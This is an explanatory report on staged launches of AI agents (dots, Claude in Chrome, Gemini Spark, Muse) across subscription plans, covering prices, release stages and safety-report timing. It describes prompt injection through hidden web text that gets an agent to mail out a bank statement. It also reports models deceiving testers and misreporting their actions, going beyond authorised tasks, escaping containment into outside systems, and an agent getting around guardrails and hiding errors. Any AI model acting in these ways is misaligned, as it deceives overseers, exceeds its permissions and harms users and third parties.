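# Launching AI agents to paying subscribers first, and the safety disclosures that accompany the launch

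## Subscription plans, AI agents and safety reports

In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, AI agents that look after their owner's email, calendar and web errands. It opened them only to Pro subscribers and some business customers, so most ChatGPT users could not try them. Other developers launch agents in much the same order, giving them first to people on the most expensive plans and weeks or months later to people on cheaper ones. This is a staged rollout, which opens a feature to one group after another, here in order of price. Around the time of launch, the developer usually publishes a safety report describing its risk tests, its safeguards and the remaining risks. It is not obvious that launching to paying subscribers first makes an agent safer, or what warnings the developer owes subscribers and the public, and when.

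### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot answers a person's questions with text, and nothing further happens until the person acts on it. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a computer.

In an example from OpenAI's announcement of 2 December 2026, a dot detects that a store has cut the price of a television by $300 a few weeks after a subscriber bought it there. The dot checks the store's policy and starts a refund request once the subscriber approves. A chatbot could explain how price matching works, but only if the subscriber asked. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes each dot as always on and acting without a prompt from its user.

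Some agents have less independence. Auto browse, an agent in Google's Chrome browser, works through a user's request on the web. Google's examples include comparing products and putting them in a shopping cart, or finding and booking a place to stay. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome does similar work in the same browser.

Underneath each of these products is a model, a program trained on a very large amount of text, which takes in text (and often images) and produces more text. A model alone cannot click on anything. For that the developer builds a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, time limits and rules. The two work in a loop:

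1. The harness passes the model the user's goal and a list of the available tools.
2. The model produces a request, for instance to open a certain web page.
3. The harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model as further input.
4. The model produces its next request, and so on until the task is finished or the harness stops it.

The harness can also hold certain requests until the user approves them. The product consists of the model and the harness, along with a name, a price and terms of use.

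The same model can pose different risks in different products. Dots debuted on a model named GPT-6 Astra, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), and subscribers to the top ChatGPT plan can also select a fast version of Astra for other work. A person who only asks a model questions risks getting a wrong answer. Inside a dot, the same model has its own cloud computer (a remote machine on which it browses), can access any mailbox the subscriber has connected, and is allowed to keep working overnight.

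Products also change while keeping their name. PYMNTS reported that dots could reach more than 4,000 apps at their debut. By December, OpenAI was advertising more than 10,000 plugins, the add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other services, and had also added to the models that power dots. A safety test of Astra in September would therefore cover only part of what a subscriber was using in December.

### Plans and prices

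A plan is a subscription level with its own price and features. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell several to individuals, and their prices have moved towards the same few amounts. When OpenAI introduced Go in the United States, it set Go at $8 a month and Plus at $20. Plus still cost $20 in December 2026. The three Pro prices come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026) lists all the prices for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Google listed its prices in late November 2026.

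| US price per month | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Free | Free | Free |
| Under $10 | Go ($8) | – | AI Plus ($4.99) |
| About $20 | Plus | Pro | AI Pro ($19.99) |
| About $100 | Pro 100 | Max | AI Ultra, lower level ($99.99) |
| About $200 | Pro 200 | Ultra | AI Ultra, upper level ($199.99) |
| $500 | Pro 500 | – | – |

"Pro" means a $20 plan at Anthropic and Google but a plan costing $100 or more at OpenAI, so an agent "for Pro subscribers" may be open to a fairly broad public or to a narrow one. Plan names and prices also change. Until October 2026, Anthropic sold its $100 and $200 plans as Max 5x and Max 20x, so an older announcement about "Max" covers both. ChatGPT Pro had a single price of $200 when OpenAI introduced Go.

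More expensive plans mostly give subscribers more use of the same things. Claude's Max plan, for example, allows five times the usage of Pro, and Google's Ultra has limits up to 20 times those of AI Pro. Developers also sell early access. In *What is the Max plan?*, Anthropic promises subscribers priority access to new features and models. Google offers Ultra subscribers first access to advanced features such as Tasks in Gemini, its assistant app, in some countries. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* listed "early access to new features" among the benefits of Plus and a "research preview of new features" among those of Pro, its most expensive plan. A research preview is an early release that the developer calls unfinished.

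At the end of 2026 the three agents described above all required a subscription, though not an equally expensive one:

- Google included auto browse in every paid plan, from $4.99 upwards, but only in the United States and India.
- Claude in Chrome began with the $20 Pro plan, as Anthropic set out in its comparison of plans.
- Dots began with the $20 Plus plan after OpenAI widened access in December.

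In these cases, users need a paid subscription to use the product, but not necessarily to use the model. A free Claude user can chat with Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, but cannot use Claude in Chrome or schedule tasks. Free users can still use some agents. In June 2026, the free version of ChatGPT included limited use of deep research, which searches the web and writes up what it finds, and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

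At a press briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. By these rough figures, about 8 percent of users, or one in twelve, pay for a subscription.

The fraction is approximate, since both numbers are rounded and one counts people active in a given week while the other counts subscriptions. The 100 million also includes seats that employers pay for, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. For February 2026, the same article gives more than 900 million weekly users, over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million business ones, which puts the paying share between 6 and 7 percent. That share has since grown, but a launch to all subscribers would still leave out more than nine users in ten, and a launch to Pro subscribers reaches only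 part of the 8 percent who pay.

### What can go wrong with an agent

The risk most specific to agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file to make an agent act against its user. Suppose a subscriber asks an agent to find a cheaper internet contract. One of the comparison sites contains a line of white text on a white background, which the subscriber doesn't see. It tells any AI assistant to search the user's mailbox for the latest bank statement and send it to a certain address.

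However, the harness passes the page's text to the model along with the subscriber's request, and no model can always tell the two apart. If the model outputs a command to search the mailbox and the harness runs it, the bank statement could then be sent to a stranger.

The attacker in this example does not need a subscription, only a page that somebody's agent will open. The attack also depends on the agent's combination of tools. The same hidden line can do much less harm if the agent reads the open web but cannot search a mailbox or send anything. Developers test for the problem by planting such instructions and measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. The rate depends on the model, the harness and the set of attacks, so a figure for one product does not carry over to another.

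Agents can also do damage without an attacker. A model may misread a date and book the wrong night, or take a vague remark for an order and cancel a contract. Chatbots often make similar errors, but the user may catch them on the screen before acting on them, whereas an agent will already have made the booking. The usual safeguard is to request approval before a step that costs money or is hard to undo, and dots do this for every purchase. Too many requests would defeat the purpose of having an agent. OpenAI said in December that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions, so the safeguard depends on which actions count as important.

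Private data can leak through an ordinary mistake as well as through an attack. An assistant needs a lot of information to be useful, and dots can draw on email, calendars and files, and on health and financial information if the subscriber shares it. The same dot fills in forms and drafts messages to other people, so it can put a detail from one place into another where it does not belong. Some safeguards make a leak impossible instead of relying on the model to avoid it. ChatGPT Wallet, the payment service that dots can use in the United States, keeps the card details from both the dot and the shop, so the dot cannot reveal them.

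Users can also misuse agents. An agent that can fill in many forms can fill in fraudulent ones, and an agent that writes and runs code can look for weak points in other people's websites. The developer therefore has to guard against misuse by its own customers, and a paid subscription shows only that a payment went through. Anthropic seems to take this view of its $200 plan. Infobae reports that the company is lifting the five-hour usage limit for verified Ultra accounts, while newer accounts keep the limit until they complete verification. Anthropic says this condition is meant to prevent fraud and abuse.

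### Safety reports and risk frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic call their safety reports system cards, while Google mostly uses the older term model card. In these reports, the developer generally describes what it released, how it tested it and what it did about the results. OpenAI collects its reports on a separate site, *Deployment safety*. The recent ones vary widely and include a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, which generates images, and another titled GPT-6 Cyber. Several are addenda that extend an existing card to a newer model. For example, the report on GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card.

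Dots ran on the Astra model at launch, but Dots and Astra have separate system cards. Knowing that a system card exists is therefore of little use without knowing whether it covers the model or the product, and which version.

Many of these reports are based on a risk framework, a standing policy in which the developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Developers generally pick a few fields in which a very capable model could do great harm, define levels of capability in each, set protective measures for each level, and test new models against the levels.

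The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covered biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and it set two levels. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before deployment. A model reaches Critical if it could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have the safeguards in place during development as well.

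That version defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An agent that forwards one subscriber's bank statement to a thief does far less harm than that. A model can therefore stay below every level in the framework while the agent built on it remains easy to attack, and a model rated High may only answer questions about recipes in another product. The capability level mainly describes the model and what the worst users might do with it. Someone about to connect a mailbox needs to know about the product, and that information is in the parts of a safety report on prompt injection, approvals and data.

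Few subscribers are likely to read system cards. The regular readers are probably outside safety researchers, journalists, officials, rival developers and security staff at companies considering a purchase. OpenAI allows for these security staff in its terms for dots, which Enterprise customers can use at no extra charge until 13 January 2027 so that teams can work out what controls they need before billing starts. OpenAI introduced a Privacy Center at the same time for people who want to manage their own privacy choices. It covers what dots can access and do, and how the company uses users' information.

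## The stages from announcement to general release

An agent usually goes through several stages, each with its own group of users, before it reaches everyone the developer intends it for. Developers use roughly the names below. Few products go through all eight stages, and the order varies. Internal use, for instance, often starts before the announcement.

| Stage | Who can use the product | What sets it apart |
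|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Possibly nobody outside the developer | The public knows of the product, which may exist only as a demonstration |
| Internal use | Employees | They do real work with it, and the developer can switch it off without letting down a customer |
| Trusted testers | Outsiders whom the developer picks | Their main job is to find faults |
| Waitlist | Outsiders who sign up | The developer decides when each of them gets in |
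| Research preview | Often subscribers to one or two plans | The developer calls the product unfinished and wants to learn how people use it |
| Beta | Usually a larger group | The main features are settled, and most of the remaining work is on faults |
| Limited preview | Certain customers, organisations or countries | The product may be nearly finished, but the developer restricts who gets in |
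| General availability | Everyone on the plans the developer has chosen | The developer calls the product finished |

A product can also be at two stages at once. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra would go to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", while its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities would be available only to a small group of trusted testers.

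### Labels without a standard

No outside body decides what a developer must do before using one of these names. Solaiman (2023) noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that AI had no standards body for releases and no overarching standard for a responsible release. Labels still vary between developers, and even within one company.

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer professional tasks. Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) found the word "preview" in OpenAI's help pages but not in the launch post or the pages for the API, which other companies use to build the models into their own software. OpenAI did not define what the label changed. Every Plus and Pro subscriber could use the preview, and some got it without choosing it, because new Work chats that used Astra or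 Sol through the default setting moved to the new versions automatically.

Workspace agents are agents that a company's staff can build and share with each other. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu Release Notes* (2026) declared them "generally available" on 22 May 2026 in Business, Enterprise and Edu, the ChatGPT plans for organisations. The announcement named no plan for individuals, so the GPT-6.2 "preview" was open on more plans than this "general" release. Eleven days later, OpenAI used the "preview" label for Sites, a tool for building small web applications, which only eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces could try.

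"Generally available" can also mean available to anyone who pays by the minute. In September 2026, OpenAI made its voice model GPT-Live 1 generally available in the API at five cents per minute of conversation, plus the cost of any other model or tool it called. Readers still have to check which customers a developer means by the term.

### Solaiman's gradient of release

Irene Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, proposed a description of releases that does not depend on developers' labels. It asks how much of a system outsiders can reach. From systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022, Solaiman drew six levels:

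1. **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system, though the public may know that it exists.
2. **Gradual or staged.** The developer releases the system in steps and uses the time between them to study and reduce risks.
3. **Hosted.** The model runs on the developer's servers, and people use it through a simple interface such as ChatGPT.
4. **Cloud-based or API.** Programmers can query the model from their own software and sometimes adapt it, while the developer can still monitor what they do.
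5. **Downloadable.** People can run the model on their own machines, but the developer keeps back some components, such as the training data.
6. **Fully open.** Anyone can obtain every component.

More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but give the developer less control over its use. The developer can close the account of a ChatGPT subscriber who misuses an agent, but it can't cut off someone running a copy of the model on their own computer. In 2022, for example, Stability AI began with a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) later, but they leaked after 12 days.

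A paid preview of an agent falls at the hosted level. The model stays on the developer's servers, and a researcher who subscribes sees little more than its inputs and outputs. Solaiman treats payment separately, under the choice between gated and public access. Gating means admitting only some groups in order to block risky or unsuitable uses. A price also limits who gets access, but it does not screen for what they plan to do.

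The preview also partly fits the staged level, since its audience grows in steps. Solaiman's main example of staging is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest, while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Early users of GPT-2 therefore had a weaker system, whereas the first subscribers in a paid preview commonly get the most capable version and later stages add more people.

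The gradient describes access to a model, which limits its use for agents. A chatbot and an agent that can send email from a subscriber's account are both "hosted". Solaiman described hosted use as usually simple input and output, which was fair in early 2023 but leaves out most of what an agent does.

### Three measures of delay

Dates are easier to compare than labels, and three differences between dates cover most of what matters here:

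- The **announcement gap** is the number of days from the public announcement to the first use by outsiders.
- The **plan gap** is the number of days from access on the first plan to access on the next.
- The **disclosure lag** is the number of days from the first use by outsiders to the publication of a safety report that covers what they use.

Any of them can be zero. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on the day it announced the models, and their system card carries the same date.

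The voice mode of GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, is a fuller example. OpenAI presented it on 13 May 2024. Users could interrupt the new voice mid-sentence, and it could respond to their emotions. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* (2024), a small number of paying users received it on 30 July, so the announcement gap was 78 days. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) followed on 8 August, a disclosure lag of 9 days. (The lag for deep research, in February 2025, was 23 days.) OpenAI wrote in the card that it evaluates new models and builds in safeguards before deploying them. If so, the 9-day delay was in publishing the results, not in doing the tests.

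The first users of the voice mode were all on the same plan, so this stage had no gap between plans. ChatGPT Work had a short one in 2026. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, rolls out GPT-5.6 model family* reported that it would start on the Pro, Enterprise and education plans and reach Plus and Business within days. Solaiman thought that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. A gap of a few days may reveal technical faults, but it leaves little time to study social effects.

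The figures for the voice mode also depend on what one counts as the product. Two days after the announcement, Willison (2024) pointed out in *ChatGPT in "4o" mode is not running the new features yet* that Plus subscribers already had the GPT-4o model but not the new voice. For the model, the gap between announcement and release was close to zero and the lag from release to the August system card was about 87 days, compared with 78 and 9 days for the voice mode.

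It is also unclear who counts as an outsider. OpenAI gave a few users the voice mode by accident in June. Willison (2024), in *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview*, recorded the mistake on 28 June, after one of them had filmed the model telling a story. Counting from that date shortens the announcement gap to 46 days and lengthens the disclosure lag to 41. Outside testers had also been using it, and The Decoder's *OpenAI begins alpha testing new AI voice feature for ChatGPT Plus* put their number at more than 100, working in 45 languages. The most useful rule is probably to count from when people first use a product for their own purposes with the developer's permission. This excludes the testers and the accidental release, and keeps 30 July as the starting date.

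### What fills an announcement gap

OpenAI spent part of the 78 days on safety work. The testers mentioned by The Decoder were red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI also restricted the model to a few preset voices to protect privacy. The company said in a statement printed in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *OpenAI launches advanced Voice Mode to Plus users* that it had been working on the safety and quality of voice conversations since the demonstration.

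Marketing probably also accounts for some of the gap. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice features launching today* concluded that OpenAI had shown the feature before it was ready to launch, because of "safety concerns and other issues". OpenAI demonstrated it the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, and a company that wants to upstage a rival has a reason not to wait for the finished product. A long gap can therefore mean either that the developer tested for a long time or only that it announced early.

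A more mundane reason for staged release is limited computing capacity. Every conversation or agent task uses computing power, and opening a popular feature to millions of people at once could slow it down for everyone. Adding users in batches lets the developer see how much computing power each batch uses and correct mistakes while few people are affected. OpenAI gave the second reason for the staged release of its voice mode. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI to make GPT-4o Advanced Voice available* said the company would start with a small group and "expand based on what we learn".

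Laws and governments can delay a release in some countries or everywhere. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business Release Notes* (2026) announced a Codex feature that turns a recorded demonstration into a reusable skill, but it was not available at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Privacy laws there are a likely reason, since the feature records what happens on a screen. According to Constellation Research, GPT-5.6 began as a limited preview because OpenAI was waiting for the US government to sign off on it.

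OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a longer gap between announcement and release than the voice mode. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Part of that time went on safety testing, for which OpenAI invited outside researchers to apply, and part on a change of plan. In February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that o3 would appear as part of GPT-5 rather than as a separate model, but he reversed this in April. OpenAI published the system card on the day of release, so the disclosure lag was zero.

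Deep research, an agent that ran on a version of o3, opened to Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025. That was 44 days after OpenAI announced o3 and ten weeks before subscribers could select o3 itself. The length of the wait for o3 therefore depends on whether one counts its use within an agent.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, which never reached users

Some products never reach general release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, to handle complex tasks with less human assistance. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release after internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back.

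Both faults are serious in an agent because a subscriber who leaves it to work overnight relies on it to keep to the task and report truthfully on what it did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* added that the model had done worse than the previous version in two unnamed safety evaluations, and called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

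The shelving is fairly good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, even one only weeks away. However, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only 50 days after the shelving.

The announcement gap for GPT-6.1 Astra has no end date. The disclosure lag starts when outsiders first use a model, so it never began for this one. By this measure OpenAI was never late with a safety report on the model, although the test results were clearly of public interest. Most of what the public learned came from the press.

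A model can also affect outsiders before any of them can use it. According to The Free Press Journal, two OpenAI models escaped containment from July onwards and broke into Hugging Face's platform, and another accessed Australia's health system database. Rai called the model in the Australian case experimental. The stages describe who may use a product, but these incidents affected people who were not users.

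### Hard cases

A waitlist is a real stage if admitting everybody takes two months, but if it takes an hour, the launch is general availability with a sign-up form. The useful figure for a waitlist is how long a person who joins today will wait. The announcement gap ends when the first person is admitted, so it understates the wait for most people. The first users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode waited 78 days, while OpenAI told other Plus subscribers to expect it in the fall. VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens limited access to ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode on mobile* reported that it was unclear how OpenAI was choosing the initial group, so subscribers could not estimate their own wait.

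A preview may also last a year or more. Google kept the beta label on Gmail from 2004 to 2009, by which time many millions of people relied on it for email. The label gave some indication of how finished Google considered the product, but very little of how many people a fault could hurt. It makes more sense to judge an agent's release stage by who has access than to wait for the developer to drop the word "preview".

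Employees may not be able to use a product as soon as it is available to their organisation. Digital Matters reported that GPT-6.2 was available to Enterprise and Edu customers from the first day, but was switched off until a workspace's owner enabled it. If a company took a month to do so, its employees would have waited a month longer than OpenAI's dates show. The plan gap should be measured from the day the plan allows access, since the rest of the delay is the customer's decision.

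Usage caps are harder to deal with. When deep research came to ChatGPT Work in September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* (2026) listed it for Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu, but each task used up part of the subscriber's existing allowance or credits. If one plan allows five agent tasks a month and a more expensive plan allows 250, the plan gap is zero when both start on the same day, yet the second subscriber can run 50 times as many tasks. A fair comparison would give the cap alongside the date. The disclosure lag should still start with the first permitted task, however low the cap, because a prompt injection can succeed in a single task.

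## How developers order a launch across plans

The table lists eight agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta launched between January 2025 and October 2026. Five were first offered on plans costing about $100 a month or more. Auto browse and Claude Duet were also available on the $20 plan from the start, and Meta's Muse was free.

| Agent | First users | Later steps | Plan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
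| Operator (OpenAI) | January 2025: Pro, $200 | Replaced by ChatGPT agent | Never reached Plus |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 July 2025: Pro, outside Europe | 21 July: Plus and Team. Later: Enterprise, Edu and Europe | 4 days |
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | 26 August 2025: 1,000 Max subscribers | 16 September: 10,000 Max subscribers. 29 September: rest of the Max waitlist. 24 November: all of Max. 18 December: all paid plans. August 2026: general availability | 114 days |
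| Auto browse (Google) | January 2026: AI Pro and Ultra, US | October: AI Pro and Ultra on Android in India. 3 December: AI Plus, US and India | About 10 months |
| Gemini Spark (Google) | May 2026: trusted testers, then Ultra in the US | 16 July: Ultra in most countries. 24 July: AI Pro in the US. End of July: AI Pro in over 160 more countries | About 2 months |
| Muse (Meta) | 8 September 2026: adults in the US, free | 24 November: UK. Also Mexico | None |
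| Dots (OpenAI) | 29 September 2026: Pro and Business Premium, and Enterprise if an administrator allowed it | 19 November: a few Plus subscribers and all of Business Standard. 2 December: Plus worldwide, and Europe | 64 days |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | 21 October 2026: waitlist for Pro and Max, US | Still a waitlist after 30 October | None |

### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI offered Operator, which navigated websites for its users, only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers. The company later combined Operator's abilities with those of deep research in a new product, ChatGPT agent, and planned to retire Operator within weeks. ChatGPT agent gave Plus subscribers their first OpenAI agent that could act on websites, about six months after Pro subscribers got Operator.

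OpenAI intended a much shorter wait for ChatGPT agent. On Thursday 17 July 2025, it promised access to Pro subscribers by the end of the day, to Plus and Team subscribers over the next few days, and to Enterprise and Edu customers in the following weeks. According to BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* (2025), all Pro subscribers outside Europe got access, but OpenAI delayed Plus and Team access until Monday because of "higher-than-expected demand". Subscribers in Europe had to wait longer, regardless of their plan.

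Dots took longer to reach Plus. OpenAI launched them at DevDay, its annual developer conference, and gave each Pro subscriber one dot. The exceptions were subscribers in the European Economic Area (EEA), the United Kingdom and Switzerland, who got none in September, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026).

On 19 November OpenAI opened dots to a small number of Plus subscribers and to everyone on Business Standard, the lower of the two Business levels. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for ChatGPT, wrote that he was looking forward to more feedback. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say whether the Plus testers would keep their access. On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and to Europe.

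The plan gap from Pro to Plus was 64 days. It would be 51 days if measured from launch to the November test, but ordinary Plus subscribers could not join that test. Europe had no plan gap because Plus and Pro opened there together, at the same time as Plus opened in the United States.

OpenAI did not explain in its December post why Pro subscribers got access first. It has still not given a date for access for free users, and Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that the company had "no specifics to share" when asked about them.

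### Anthropic's agents

Anthropic opened Claude in Chrome in batches within a single plan. The dates in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show that Max subscribers who never joined the waitlist got access on 24 November 2025, three months after the first 1,000 Max subscribers. Pro subscribers followed 24 days later. The 114-day plan gap in the table is measured from the first Max subscribers' access, so it overstates the advantage that most Max subscribers had over Pro subscribers.

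In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic said it began with a pilot for safety, so it could test the extension while strengthening its defences against prompt injection. It said those defences gave it the confidence to make the extension generally available in August 2026. Every paid plan had been in the beta since December, so no new plan gained access. The bigger change was that Claude no longer needed the user's approval for every action.

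Anthropic moved faster with Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the subscriber's own computer. Max subscribers with a Mac got the research preview on 12 January 2026, and Pro subscribers got it on 16 January. When Anthropic extended Cowork to the web and mobile phones in July, it started with Max subscribers again.

Claude Duet, a personal agent that works in the background on its own remote computer, is Anthropic's closest equivalent to dots. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026) describes it as a research preview with a waitlist, open to Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. Applicants must give their company, phone type and a short description of the work they would give the agent, according to Engadget's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you*. Anthropic could use those answers to pick a varied group of testers,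 or admit people in the order they applied.

Anthropic says it is running the preview because it is still testing Duet's judgment about when to message people. It has also said that the $20 plan will include Duet at general availability, so subscribers have no reason to buy Max just to get access. Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* (2026), written after Anthropic renamed its plans on 30 October, still lists Duet as open only through the waitlist.

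### Google's agents

Google used two different launch orders in 2026. It released auto browse in late January as a preview on its middle and most expensive plans at the same time, and set no date for a wider release. *Chrome's New AI Can Shop and Log In for You* (Captain, 2026) lists the plans' US prices as $19.99 and $249.99, so subscribers who paid about 12 times as much did not get access earlier.

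The Android version is harder to date. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, dates it to May, but Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, reported on 18 August that US subscribers were only then receiving it. Both could be right if May was the start of a slow rollout. India followed in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini In Google Chrome Now Live On Android In India*, reports that the assistant that summarises pages and answers questions was free there, while auto browse required AI Pro or Ultra. Google also split the features this way in the United States.

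On 3 December Jacob Bank, a vice-president of product at Google, announced that AI Plus subscribers in both countries could use auto browse too. He invited them to tell him about any issues, but gave no reason for the timing.

Gemini Spark started on a higher plan, Ultra. It sorts a subscriber's inbox, updates calendars and watches for events such as a flight delay, even when the app is closed. Google presented it at its I/O conference in May 2026 and opened it to Ultra subscribers in the United States later that month. *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported on 16 July that Google was extending it to Ultra subscribers wherever the Gemini app is available, except in the EEA, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria. A week later, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) reported that AI Pro subscribers in the United States were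 getting it.

By the end of July, AI Pro subscribers in more than 160 other countries were also gaining access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords*. Ultra subscribers outside the United States therefore got access only about two weeks before AI Pro subscribers. The EEA, Switzerland and the UK were still excluded on 9 September, and Constantin (2026) found in *Google adds three features to its AI plans* that Google gave no reason.

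The agents may have launched on different plans because they run for different lengths of time. Auto browse works on a request and then stops, whereas Spark can keep running all day, so Spark probably costs more to run per subscriber.

### Muse, which was free from the first day

On 8 September 2026, Meta released its Muse agent to adults in the United States without selling early access. The basic version was free, and Meta offered plans at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use. Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks* reports that Meta expected most people to stay on the free version.

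Muse is cheaper to access than dots but can do much the same things. It connects to email, calendars, payments, health apps and smart-home devices. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that keeps working while the user is away.

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had held Muse back in April to make it more secure. He said the extra work had allowed Meta to "hit the minimum bar we needed to" before releasing it. The additions included a second agent that monitors what Muse is about to do and sometimes makes it ask for permission. Meta thus spent about five months on security before the public had access, while OpenAI and Anthropic made some of their improvements after subscribers had begun using their agents.

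Meta's own staff were still reporting failures in the week of the launch. The Business Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* describes several internal posts that Reuters had seen:

- An employee asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent got around its guardrails and exposed the person's private iCloud photos.
- Another employee told it to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without reporting them.
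- Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, kept getting logged out, sometimes several times within a few minutes.

The photo incident is the most serious, since an agent that can get around its guardrails by accident might also do so for an attacker. The other two are closer to ordinary software faults. These are individual complaints, and the number of people testing Muse inside Meta is unknown, so they are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Another employee found Muse so useful on a three-week honeymoon that they called it "the third participant". Meta did not comment on the incidents.

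Muse reached the UK on 24 November, 77 days after the US launch and eight days before dots did. Two British regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority, held talks with Meta beforehand. Meta committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, and the talks also led to changes meant to make the terms and conditions fairer.

Reuters had reported more staff complaints the week before. In one, Muse delivered a message containing random bank account balances. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) adds that most of the problems are understood to come from a bug that Meta has since fixed. By then people in the United States had downloaded Muse millions of times, so such a bug could have affected far more people than one in a preview for 1,000 subscribers.

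Meta later opened Muse in Mexico, the first Latin American country to get it. Meta has so far expanded access country by country, and within each country anyone over 18 could start without paying.

### Other limits on access

Paying for the right plan is only one of the conditions a user has to meet. On 20 November 2026, an American with ChatGPT Pro could use a dot, but a German with the same plan could not. An American on Plus could use one only if OpenAI had picked them for the test. Access for an employee of an Enterprise customer depended on the company's administrator, and a 17-year-old could not use one on any plan.

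**Country.** Developers mostly launch first in the United States, and often last in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. A plan can also be sold in a country where the agent isn't available. Google sells AI Plus in more than 160 countries and territories but includes auto browse in only two. OpenAI extended dots to Europe and to the cheaper plan on the same day, although nothing required it to do both at once.

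OpenAI limits dots to people aged 18 and over, and Meta does the same for Muse in the United States, the UK and Mexico. Neither company had lowered the minimum age by the time it opened its agent to more plans or countries.

Developers differ on whether to give companies access early or late. OpenAI included Business Premium and Enterprise in the first stage of the dots launch, but Anthropic left its Team and Enterprise plans out of the Duet preview. Anthropic released Claude in Chrome to those two plans on the same day as Pro, with controls that let an administrator block certain websites or turn the extension off for the whole organisation.

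In September, Enterprise administrators had to allow dots before employees could use them. Dots have been on by default since 2 December, which probably gives many more employees access to them.

OpenAI capped ChatGPT agent at 400 messages a month on Pro and 40 on Plus and Team, and let subscribers buy more. Samir Ahmed, who leads work on dots at OpenAI, told Engadget that the daily caps for dots differ between Plus and Pro, but would not give the numbers. A dot chooses between models in the same way on both plans. Any job it starts in Codex or ChatGPT Work counts towards the subscriber's ordinary allowance.

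Claude Duet shares an allowance with the subscriber's other Claude tools. Anthropic has it check connected accounts only every few hours because constant checking would use up the allowance much faster.

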